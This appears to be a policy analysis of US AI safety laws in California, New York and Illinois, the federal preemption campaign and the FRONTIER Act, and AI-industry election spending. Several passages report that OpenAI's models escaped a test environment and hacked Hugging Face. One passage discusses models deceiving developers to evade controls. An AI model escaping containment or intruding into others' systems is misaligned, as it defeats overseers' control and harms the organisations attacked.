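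The final bill gave OpenAI only a small part of what it asked for. A state office may accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of some of California's requirements if they are at least as strict, but signing a voluntary agreement isn't enough.

SB 53 gave Anthropic much more of what it had requested in 2024. Companies write their own safety frameworks and normally have 15 days to report incidents. The bill excludes contractors from its whistleblower rules, creates no new regulator, and requires no checks on cloud customers. But it left out the liability rule that Anthropic had offered in exchange for lighter oversight. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that transparency alone would allow companies to declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 lets the state fine a company that breaks its own framework, but a vague framework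 contains few commitments that a company could be fined for breaking.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. By February 2026 a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the new law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had complied, and that the attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

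### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Its sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, later became a target of election spending by the AI industry. Like SB 53, the bill required a published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The version that reached Governor Kathy Hochul gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten and thirty times California's maximum.

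The Act takes effect in January 2027. New York governors often negotiate changes before they sign a bill, so the figures above are a better guide to what legislators wanted than to what companies will face. OpenAI's description suggests a law close to California's. In July 2026, Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that New York had shown that other states could adopt California's approach.

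Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law adds annual independent audits from 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required them in California. SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take reasonable care, whereas Lehane describes the Illinois audits as independent verification of key disclosures.

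OpenAI backed the Illinois bill before it became law, but it also tried to limit state laws. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as steps towards a common standard, but wanted a comprehensive federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks. In his July essay, Lehane called this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national one. He also warned states against "policy creep" and against taking on technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

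### California in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls the company the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another organisation's computers, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. A month earlier, its own models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

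When lawmakers narrowed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident in 2025 to satisfy opponents, they may have excluded from its reporting requirements the kind of escape that later persuaded OpenAI to ask for stronger rules. Under the law, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A model stealing another company's data without hurting anyone wouldn't obviously qualify.

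OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want the proposals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could create a "moat" by raising costs for newer competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had already done expensive engineering work on its security. But SB 53's main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Unless California lowers that threshold or applies the new rules to smaller developers, OpenAI's proposal would do little harm to most start-ups.

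On September 9 OpenAI endorsed two more frontier bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, which the legislature had already passed. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) describes SB 813 as a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. Newsom signed both bills that month. As Lehane describes them, the bills regulate assessors and auditors but don't require developers to hire them, so they don't restore the audit requirement that California dropped from SB 53.

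Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills it now supported, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI's support came too late to help the bills pass the legislature, but Newsom could still have vetoed them. In the same essay, Lehane backed independent audits in a frontier bill that Massachusetts was still considering.

### Cost, open models and conflicting rules

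Opponents of both California safety bills said compliance would cost too much. Anthropic disagreed about SB 1047, calling the burden feasible for companies like itself and noting that the bill largely exempted smaller developers. The trade groups that wanted changes to SB 53 complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. But that maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. Developers can also meet some of the reporting requirements with the safety documents they already publish with new models.

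Some of the industry's demands were incompatible. Lehane asked Newsom in 2025 to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily afford. A month later, the trade groups objected that SB 53 overlooked dangerous models from small developers. Their argument was reasonable, because the governor's own expert group had warned against thresholds based on company size. But legislators had just raised the revenue threshold in response to opposition.

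Open models raised a harder problem because anyone can download and change a model once its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. SB 1047 addressed part of this by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. Anyone else who spent more than $10 million and enough computing power on retraining a model would have become responsible for the new version. But the original developer would still have had to test whether others could modify its model to cause critical harm. This duty would have fallen more heavily on open developers, because they can't take back released weights if the tests miss something.

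The final text of SB 1047 was also confusing. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" included retrained copies only if the retraining cost more than $10 million, but its testing rules applied to modifications whatever they cost. A company could reasonably have worried about how a court would read that. For SB 53, the trade groups asked lawmakers to state that a developer isn't responsible for a model that unrelated parties have substantially modified. SB 53 addresses only part of that concern, by excluding some harm caused by a model in combination with other software.

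OpenAI's most persistent objection was that state rules would conflict. Two laws conflict only if a company can't obey both. New York's proposed 72-hour deadline was stricter than California's usual 15 days, but a company that reported every incident within 72 hours would normally meet both. Differences in definitions, forms and penalties still create work, which grows with each state that passes its own law. Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but told California legislators that AI development wouldn't wait for consensus in Washington. By 2026 OpenAI was making a similar case for state action.

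### Where the companies stood

The table shows positions recorded in company letters and statements, press reports, and the September 2025 register for SB 53. A dash means that no position appears in these sources.

| Company | Open opposition | Opposition through trade groups | Requests for amendment | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | – | Exemption route while SB 53 was pending (2025); stricter SB 53 (2026) | SB 53 after it became law; RAISE Act; SB 315; SB 813; AB 1405 |
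| Anthropic | – | – | SB 1047 | SB 53; qualified support for the amended SB 1047 |
| Google | Letter of concern on SB 1047 | SB 53, as a member of CCIA | – | – |
| Meta | Letter of concern on SB 1047 | SB 53, as a member of CCIA | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | – | SB 1047, by Musk personally |
| Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 | – | – | – |

The trade-group column is the least reliable because, as with the car makers in 2019, an association's members may not share its position. Google and Meta may have wanted CCIA to fight SB 53, or they may simply not have objected.

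### Did opponents gut the bills?

The case that opponents weakened the legislation is strong for California. SB 53 has no ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, no shutdown requirement and no audits, and lawmakers cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill. According to the committee's analysis, they made the last round of cuts to address opponents' concerns.

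It is less clear that outright opposition achieved the most. The final SB 53 looks much more like Anthropic's 2024 proposal than like anything OpenAI asked for at the time. OpenAI didn't want a frontier law from a state. Anthropic did want a frontier law, yet its letter listed many of the provisions that later disappeared. The two approaches may have worked together. The campaign against SB 1047 may have helped cause the veto, after which Wiener had good reason to choose a version that at least one leading developer could support.

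On another reading, the fight over SB 1047 made later laws possible. The veto led directly to the expert report, and the report led to SB 53, which passed the state senate 37–0 in its original form. New York and Illinois then passed laws with many of the same elements. With OpenAI's support, Illinois also required independent audits, which California had dropped twice. A state that starts with disclosure can add stricter duties later, once companies have the staff and procedures to comply.

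But the claim that several firms accepted the narrower laws is true only of the later laws. Anthropic was the only one of the six firms to register support for SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI's support for stricter rules became much more specific in August 2026, after its models hacked another company. That incident and the rapid progress in AI could explain OpenAI's change of position even if the earlier political compromise had no effect.

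The companies' behaviour broadly fits the formal models' prediction that a more expensive law provokes more resistance. OpenAI openly opposed SB 1047, which could have stopped it from releasing a model, and looked for a way around SB 53, which mostly required it to publish and follow its own policies. The two cases are hard to compare, because the companies, the technology and the prospects for a federal law all changed between the bills. SB 53, the narrower law, also required little that the leading developers weren't already doing. Anthropic wrote in its letter of support, which the Assembly committee reproduced, that it and many other frontier companies already followed the required practices, but that without the law, competition could give companies growing incentives to cut them back.

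## The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had frontier AI laws. A developer that disliked them could ask Congress to override them, with or without replacing them with federal duties. The Trump administration also wanted to override state AI laws, partly for its own reasons, so what officials did isn't always evidence of what companies wanted.

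### The moratorium and the executive order

The One Big Beautiful Bill, a 2025 budget package, originally contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) treats the vote as a defeat for tech companies. An earlier Broadband Breakfast article describes it as a failure by the administration and says that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced the vote. Both descriptions can be true, but they don't show whether companies or officials pushed harder for the moratorium.

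President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave federal agencies several tasks:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the money in BEAD, a $42.5 billion programme for extending broadband.
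- Other agencies had to consider giving certain grants only to states that had no such law, or that agreed not to enforce it while the grant lasted.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws.

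Of these measures, only the FCC standard could have replaced a state duty with a federal one. The others could only weaken state laws or discourage states from passing them.

The order gave three reasons for overriding state laws: fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups; some states were forcing "ideological bias" into AI models; and some were regulating business outside their borders. The first is also the industry's main argument. The complaint about bias appears to be the administration's own, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic raised it in their letters about SB 1047.

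Broadband Breakfast reports that the tech industry welcomed the order, while Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters opposed it. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the FCC's role in the plan. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. An executive order binds federal agencies, not states, so each measure needed another legal basis.

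The order also called for a proposal to Congress, and on March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said the framework showed the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI, but warned that an overly restrictive approach might lead to legal challenges. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called the framework "light on protection".

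### Pressure on individual states

The administration also opposed a bill in Utah that closely resembled California's SB 53. HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have let whistleblowers sue and required the largest chatbot companies to publish plans for protecting children. On February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

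The letter probably contributed to the bill's failure, though bills often fail in a second chamber without federal intervention. The letter is not evidence that AI companies had asked for it. Fiefia did not obviously lose support among Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the only state law that Trump's order mentioned by name. The act banned "algorithmic discrimination", a different kind of harm from the catastrophes that frontier laws address. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President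 or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

A state that faces years of legal costs, and might lose federal grants as well, has a reason to settle for a weaker law even if nobody wins the lawsuit. But the timing doesn't prove that the suits caused Colorado's rewrite, because its legislators may have had their own doubts about the Act. If the suits did matter, it is hard to say how much of the effect came from xAI and how much from the Justice Department.

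On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Trump had ordered its chairman to issue a final statement within 90 days, a deadline that passed in March. Under the legal theory outlined in his order, a developer would deceive its users if a state made it change truthful answers. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so the developer couldn't obey both laws, and the federal one would prevail.

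Lawyers call this implied preemption, because Congress never said it wanted to override the state law, so a court has to infer that intent from the conflict. The FTC's draft used Colorado's AI Act as an example, although Colorado had replaced the Act seven weeks earlier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The theory would also be hard to apply to SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315, which require companies to publish documents and report incidents rather than change what their models tell users.

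The industry fought other state bills itself. CCIA, a national trade group, opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill anyway. When states can pass such laws over CCIA's objections, a single federal law becomes more attractive to the companies that fund the group.

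### A three-year freeze with audits attached

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have frozen state rules for AI development for three years and required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have safety plans, undergo audits, and report incidents. Penalties would have been up to $1 million per violation per day.

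*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, describes the proposal as raising California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws to a national standard. State attorneys general would have helped enforce it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office in charge, would have received $100 million a year instead of $15 million.

The draft would have added more safety duties than any earlier federal step, but it was also partly deregulatory because it would have removed some state duties without replacing them. It would have overridden California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. Trahan's office argued that AB 2013 burdened start-ups because it had no size threshold. The draft would have replaced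 SB 942's watermarking rule with voluntary standards.

States would have kept control over how people and companies use AI, and injured people could still have sued under ordinary product liability law. But the line between building a model and using it isn't always clear. If a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm, a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state is regulating development. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states predicted in a June 16 letter that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court.

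It is also unclear what would have happened after three years. Trahan's office says preemption would have expired. Broadband Breakfast reports that the transparency and audit duties would have expired too unless Congress renewed them. In that case, states would have regained their powers just as the federal duties ended, and the industry could have asked for another freeze in return for renewing those duties.

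Many safety and consumer groups disliked the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Trahan also risked a conflict with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda.

### From a freeze to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan revised the frontier provisions over seven weeks and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) sets out three tiers of developer. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and has revenue above $50 million, must publish and follow a safety framework and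 undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also hire a licensed organisation to assess its safety work continuously.

The bill's thresholds depend mainly on spending, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory that earns little. SB 53's main duties would not apply to such a laboratory because they cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The federal bill's standards are also stricter. Assessors would judge whether a very large developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, whereas SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow plans they write themselves. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. Breaking such an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

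The revised bill takes less power from the states, but it would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary says the clause is aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws would survive. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which backed the bill, wanted Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Officials would have 180 days to write the detailed rules, and agencies often miss deadlines, as the FTC did with its policy statement.

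Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected them from retaliation. State whistleblower laws would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas, but they would help only employees in states that have them.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, in which AI companies and their executives had spent heavily through super PACs. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version that would turn the clause into floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

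| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's version, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Laws on how developers build AI models, for three years | Duties on developers in three areas of frontier safety | Only state laws less protective than the federal one |
| Outside checks on developers | Licensed organisations assess every large developer | Yearly audits for large developers, continuous assessment for very large ones | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
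| Status in late November 2026 | Replaced by the July bill | In committee | Summary published, full text to follow |

Obernolte still hoped to pass the July bill before the new Congress met on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan's version would need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, but Democrats will have only 56 seats, and Trump could veto it. Any federal law will therefore need some Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature.

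### How costly is the patchwork?

In November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue. He assumes that without state laws businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity and isn't an independent estimate.

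More than nine-tenths of the saving depends on faster adoption, so modest changes to that assumption make a large difference. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much, and the tax gain fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion. If it had no effect on adoption, the total would be $39 billion. The estimate also assumes much broader preemption than the July bill contains. That bill would leave almost all state AI laws in place, so the $600 billion figure is of little use in judging the bill's value.

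Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The number introduced is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because most of the bills failed. The 131 laws cover many subjects, and few companies have to comply with all of them. For catastrophic risk, the patchwork mentioned in the FRONTIER Act's summary consists of three state laws, which share many requirements.

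Schruers has a better argument when he describes particular conflicts. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a December 1 debate, he mentioned state laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. A company might find it hard to obey both requirements. He added that states could define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. But these problems mostly concern online services and their users. The FRONTIER Act preserves state laws that protect minors, so it wouldn't remove the age-check conflict. The frontier laws also largely spare small companies.

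Fiefia replied at the same debate that states had acted because Congress hadn't. He called them "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments Congress can copy. He also objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI." State lawmakers can reduce the differences between their laws without a federal override, and Fiefia co-chairs a national task force of them for that purpose.

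States accept a federal role in governing AI. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association took a similar position on November 22, asking Congress to oversee national and international risks and leave states room to govern how people use AI. This division of responsibility weakens the case for keeping state frontier laws forever, but it supports keeping them until Congress passes something at least as strong. Butler argued for that sequence in the December debate, saying Congress should match the best state protections and let courts settle any remaining direct conflicts.

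### Preemption and its price

Executive action removed state safety duties, or tried to, without replacing them. The FTC's theory and the task force's lawsuits could override state requirements but could not create federal ones. Utah ended up without a frontier law, and Colorado with a weaker law on discrimination. These outcomes were losses for supporters of regulation, but mostly because of what the administration did. The clearest contribution to them by a single AI company was xAI's suit against Colorado, which also could only have removed duties.

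Successive proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws included more safety measures. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws for ten years without imposing any safety duties, and the Senate's 99–1 vote against it showed that preemption alone couldn't pass. The June 2026 draft combined three years of preemption with audits and published plans. The July bill added emergency powers and overrode fewer state laws. Safety groups' criticism of the June draft contributed to this narrower preemption, since Trahan's office says it made the change after hearing from them.

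OpenAI's Hugging Face incident also came shortly before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill. In the announcement from Trahan's office, a supporter cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment that week as a reason to pass it. The incident could help explain why the bill includes the power to suspend a dangerous model, but not why it requires audits, since the June draft already required them before the incident.

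Lawmakers made duties for AI companies a condition of preemption, but it is less clear which companies accepted that condition. OpenAI came closest, because its June 2026 policy agenda asked for preemption with duties attached. Anthropic also preferred federal rules but backed SB 53 without waiting for them.

CCIA's position is less clear. Schruers said in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and described the goal as a consistent national standard. A trade group that wants only consistency should be willing to accept a strict national law, and the July bill offered one. But *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill published by Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes nine organisations, and neither CCIA nor any AI developer is among them. This is weak evidence that the industry opposed the bill, because Trahan's staff chose whom to quote,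 and praise from AI companies might have made other Democrats suspicious.

A federal floor would give companies less in return for accepting federal duties, because stricter state laws would survive. Suppose federal law gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours. The July bill would probably override New York's deadline, but a floor would leave it in place, and companies would have to obey both. If a state had a shorter deadline but a much smaller fine, a court might have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

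Companies that want uniform rules may therefore lose interest in Trahan's version. They would still gain some consistency because a strong federal law would give states less reason to pass their own. But the carmakers that accepted California's terms in 2019 did so partly to get a single national standard, which a federal floor can't guarantee.

State laws also strengthen Congress's bargaining position with companies, much as the threat of legislation strengthens the regulator's in Fleckinger and Glachant's model of negotiated agreements. If courts had quickly struck down state laws in response to the administration's lawsuits, companies would have had less reason to accept federal audits. If more states pass strict laws in 2027, companies will want uniform federal rules more. Congress could then offer preemption in exchange for stronger duties than the states have managed to impose, but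 only if it is willing to override at least some of the stricter state laws.

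## Election spending by the AI industry

In August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that backs candidates who favour a single national approach to AI regulation. Adam Kovacevich runs the Chamber of Progress, the trade group that opposed both California safety bills. He thinks Anthropic's support for such bills provoked the launch, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him saying that it might never have happened otherwise. Supporters of stricter rules soon set up their own committees, partly with Anthropic's money.

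### How Leading the Future works

The main super PAC, also called Leading the Future, raises money and passes some of it to two affiliates. Think Big spends on Democratic candidates and American Mission on Republicans, so that the network has allies in Washington whichever party wins. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, runs issue ads and doesn't have to disclose its donors. Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, lead the network.

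Leading the Future copied its plan from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The groups backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000, and spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic who led the Banking Committee. Their advertisements were about local voters' concerns rather than crypto. Vlasto also does communications work for Fairshake, and two of its biggest donors, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz, are among the main funders of Leading the Future. The other main funders are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

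OpenAI's part is disputed. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, advised on creating the network. People in AI policy circles believe he also picked Vlasto to help lead it, which neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied when asked. OpenAI says Lehane was consulted at the start and is not involved now, and Leading the Future says it has never received money from the company. But in May 2026 Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, named OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project. He later said "the corporate funders all have a say". Since he also said that Leading the Future pays for his group, he may have been counting the Brockmans' donation to the super PAC as OpenAI's money.

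The network's positions have moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. After OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, Build American AI did too, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both bills. This is consistent with OpenAI having influence over the network, but Leading the Future could also have changed its message because voters were turning against the industry.

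### Meta's committees and the other side

Meta put $65 million of company money into four super PACs, including $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a group focused on California. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the project as partly an effort to counter state AI regulation. The project and the California group returned $25 million to Meta in July and August 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them.

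Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want stricter rules. Carson called the rival network, Leading the Future, "the forcing function". Like Leading the Future, his network has a nonprofit, called Public First Action, a super PAC for each party and a bipartisan one. A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, followed in June 2026. Democratic organisers founded it, with backing from technology workers, to counter industry groups.

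Sources disagree on how much Anthropic gave because it gave twice. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced $20 million for Public First Action, saying it opposed preemption of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. In July, Anthropic (2026) added another $20 million. When Axios published *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), between the two donations, Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of that total. Scripps News puts Anthropic's share of the $80 million at half, apparently by comparing Anthropic's total after the second donation with the group's total before it.

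Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either donation to influence elections, but money from Anthropic for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. The nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026 and doesn't have to disclose its donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, which can spend it on elections.

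### Pledged, raised and spent

Super PACs report their donations and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the totals their networks announce are much larger. Leading the Future began with pledges of $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $50 million from Brockman, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Andreessen and Horowitz have given $25 million each. The Brockmans gave $25 million and backed out of giving another $25 million.

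| Network | Announced total | Money received | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $140 million by April 2026 | About $75 million by its main super PAC up to March 2026, from FEC filings | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Over $80 million by June 2026 | No full public record | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Meta's committees | $65 million | $40 million after refunds | No total available |

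The $75 million combines $50.3 million for the main super PAC in 2025 (HR NEWS, 2026) with $25 million for the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Donations from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans account for almost all of the total. The final accounts suggest that much of the $140 million never arrived. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that it had just over $20 million left. Together those make about $75 million, though the nonprofit arm may have received and spent more without this being publicly reported.

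Adding up each committee's receipts would count some money twice, because the main super PAC passed $20 million to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter alone. The filings also don't always show who ultimately received the money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept saying that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

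Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, gives a lower total of $79 million, spent by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker counts independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. It leaves out overheads and the nonprofits' issue advertising, which could explain much of the gap between its total and the two networks' reported combined spending of $117 million.

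The donations are strong evidence that some owners and executives of AI companies will spend heavily to resist regulation. But Public First reports having spent more than Leading the Future, so not all AI election money counts as resistance, just as PG&E's climate lobbying didn't. Anthropic may also gain commercially from rules that it already meets. Most of Leading the Future's money came from individuals. OpenAI's safety budget wouldn't have been larger if the Brockmans had kept their $25 million, so their donation isn't evidence that the company replaced safety effort with politics. Meta's $40 million is closer to such evidence, because the company could have spent it on safety instead.

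### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The first television ad against him, in December 2025, said his approach to AI would "crush innovation" and cost jobs. Later ads attacked his past job at Palantir, a technology company that works for the federal immigration agency. Bores said he had left because of that work, and pointed out that a Palantir co-founder was a donor to Leading the Future.

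Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, after persuading legislators to accept weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties. Think Big had spent only $1.1 million against Bores by February, so most of its roughly $8 million came after the law was settled and wasn't an attempt to stop it. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supported the final Act but opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter one. Kovacevich thinks such spending is partly meant to warn other politicians that the industry will target anyone who promotes AI regulation without consulting it.

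Public First and other committees spent more to help Bores than Leading the Future spent to beat him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used FEC records to put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, which implies about $13 million from Public First. Stan and NDTV Profit give about $15 million for Public First. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026), citing Tech Influence Watch, gives the highest figure for spending in support of Bores, nearly $19 million from three AI-focused committees.

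On June 23, Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, by about 35% to 39%. The $8 million of attacks could have decided a race that close, but Lasher was already the favourite. He had the retiring congressman's endorsement, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million for him. The attacks may even have helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted that Bores was nowhere near the front of the field when Leading the Future singled him out, and that becoming its first target boosted his campaign. Because the attacks, the money spent to counter them and the press coverage all came together, nobody can separate their effects on the vote.

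Leading the Future also gained little in policy, because Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. If the aim was to frighten other legislators, the visible results are poor. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 the following month. In November, voters elected to Congress Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two bills, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, with help from Public First. Some legislators may have quietly decided not to write bills, but that would not show up in these results.

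### The November results

Of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Only 10 of Public First's 17 candidates won. But Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats in the general election. Suppose a super PAC backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 40% chance. It can expect about 42 winners even if its spending has no effect. Tech Influence Watch's "Goal achieved?" column likewise records only whether the industry's preferred outcome happened, not whether spending caused it.

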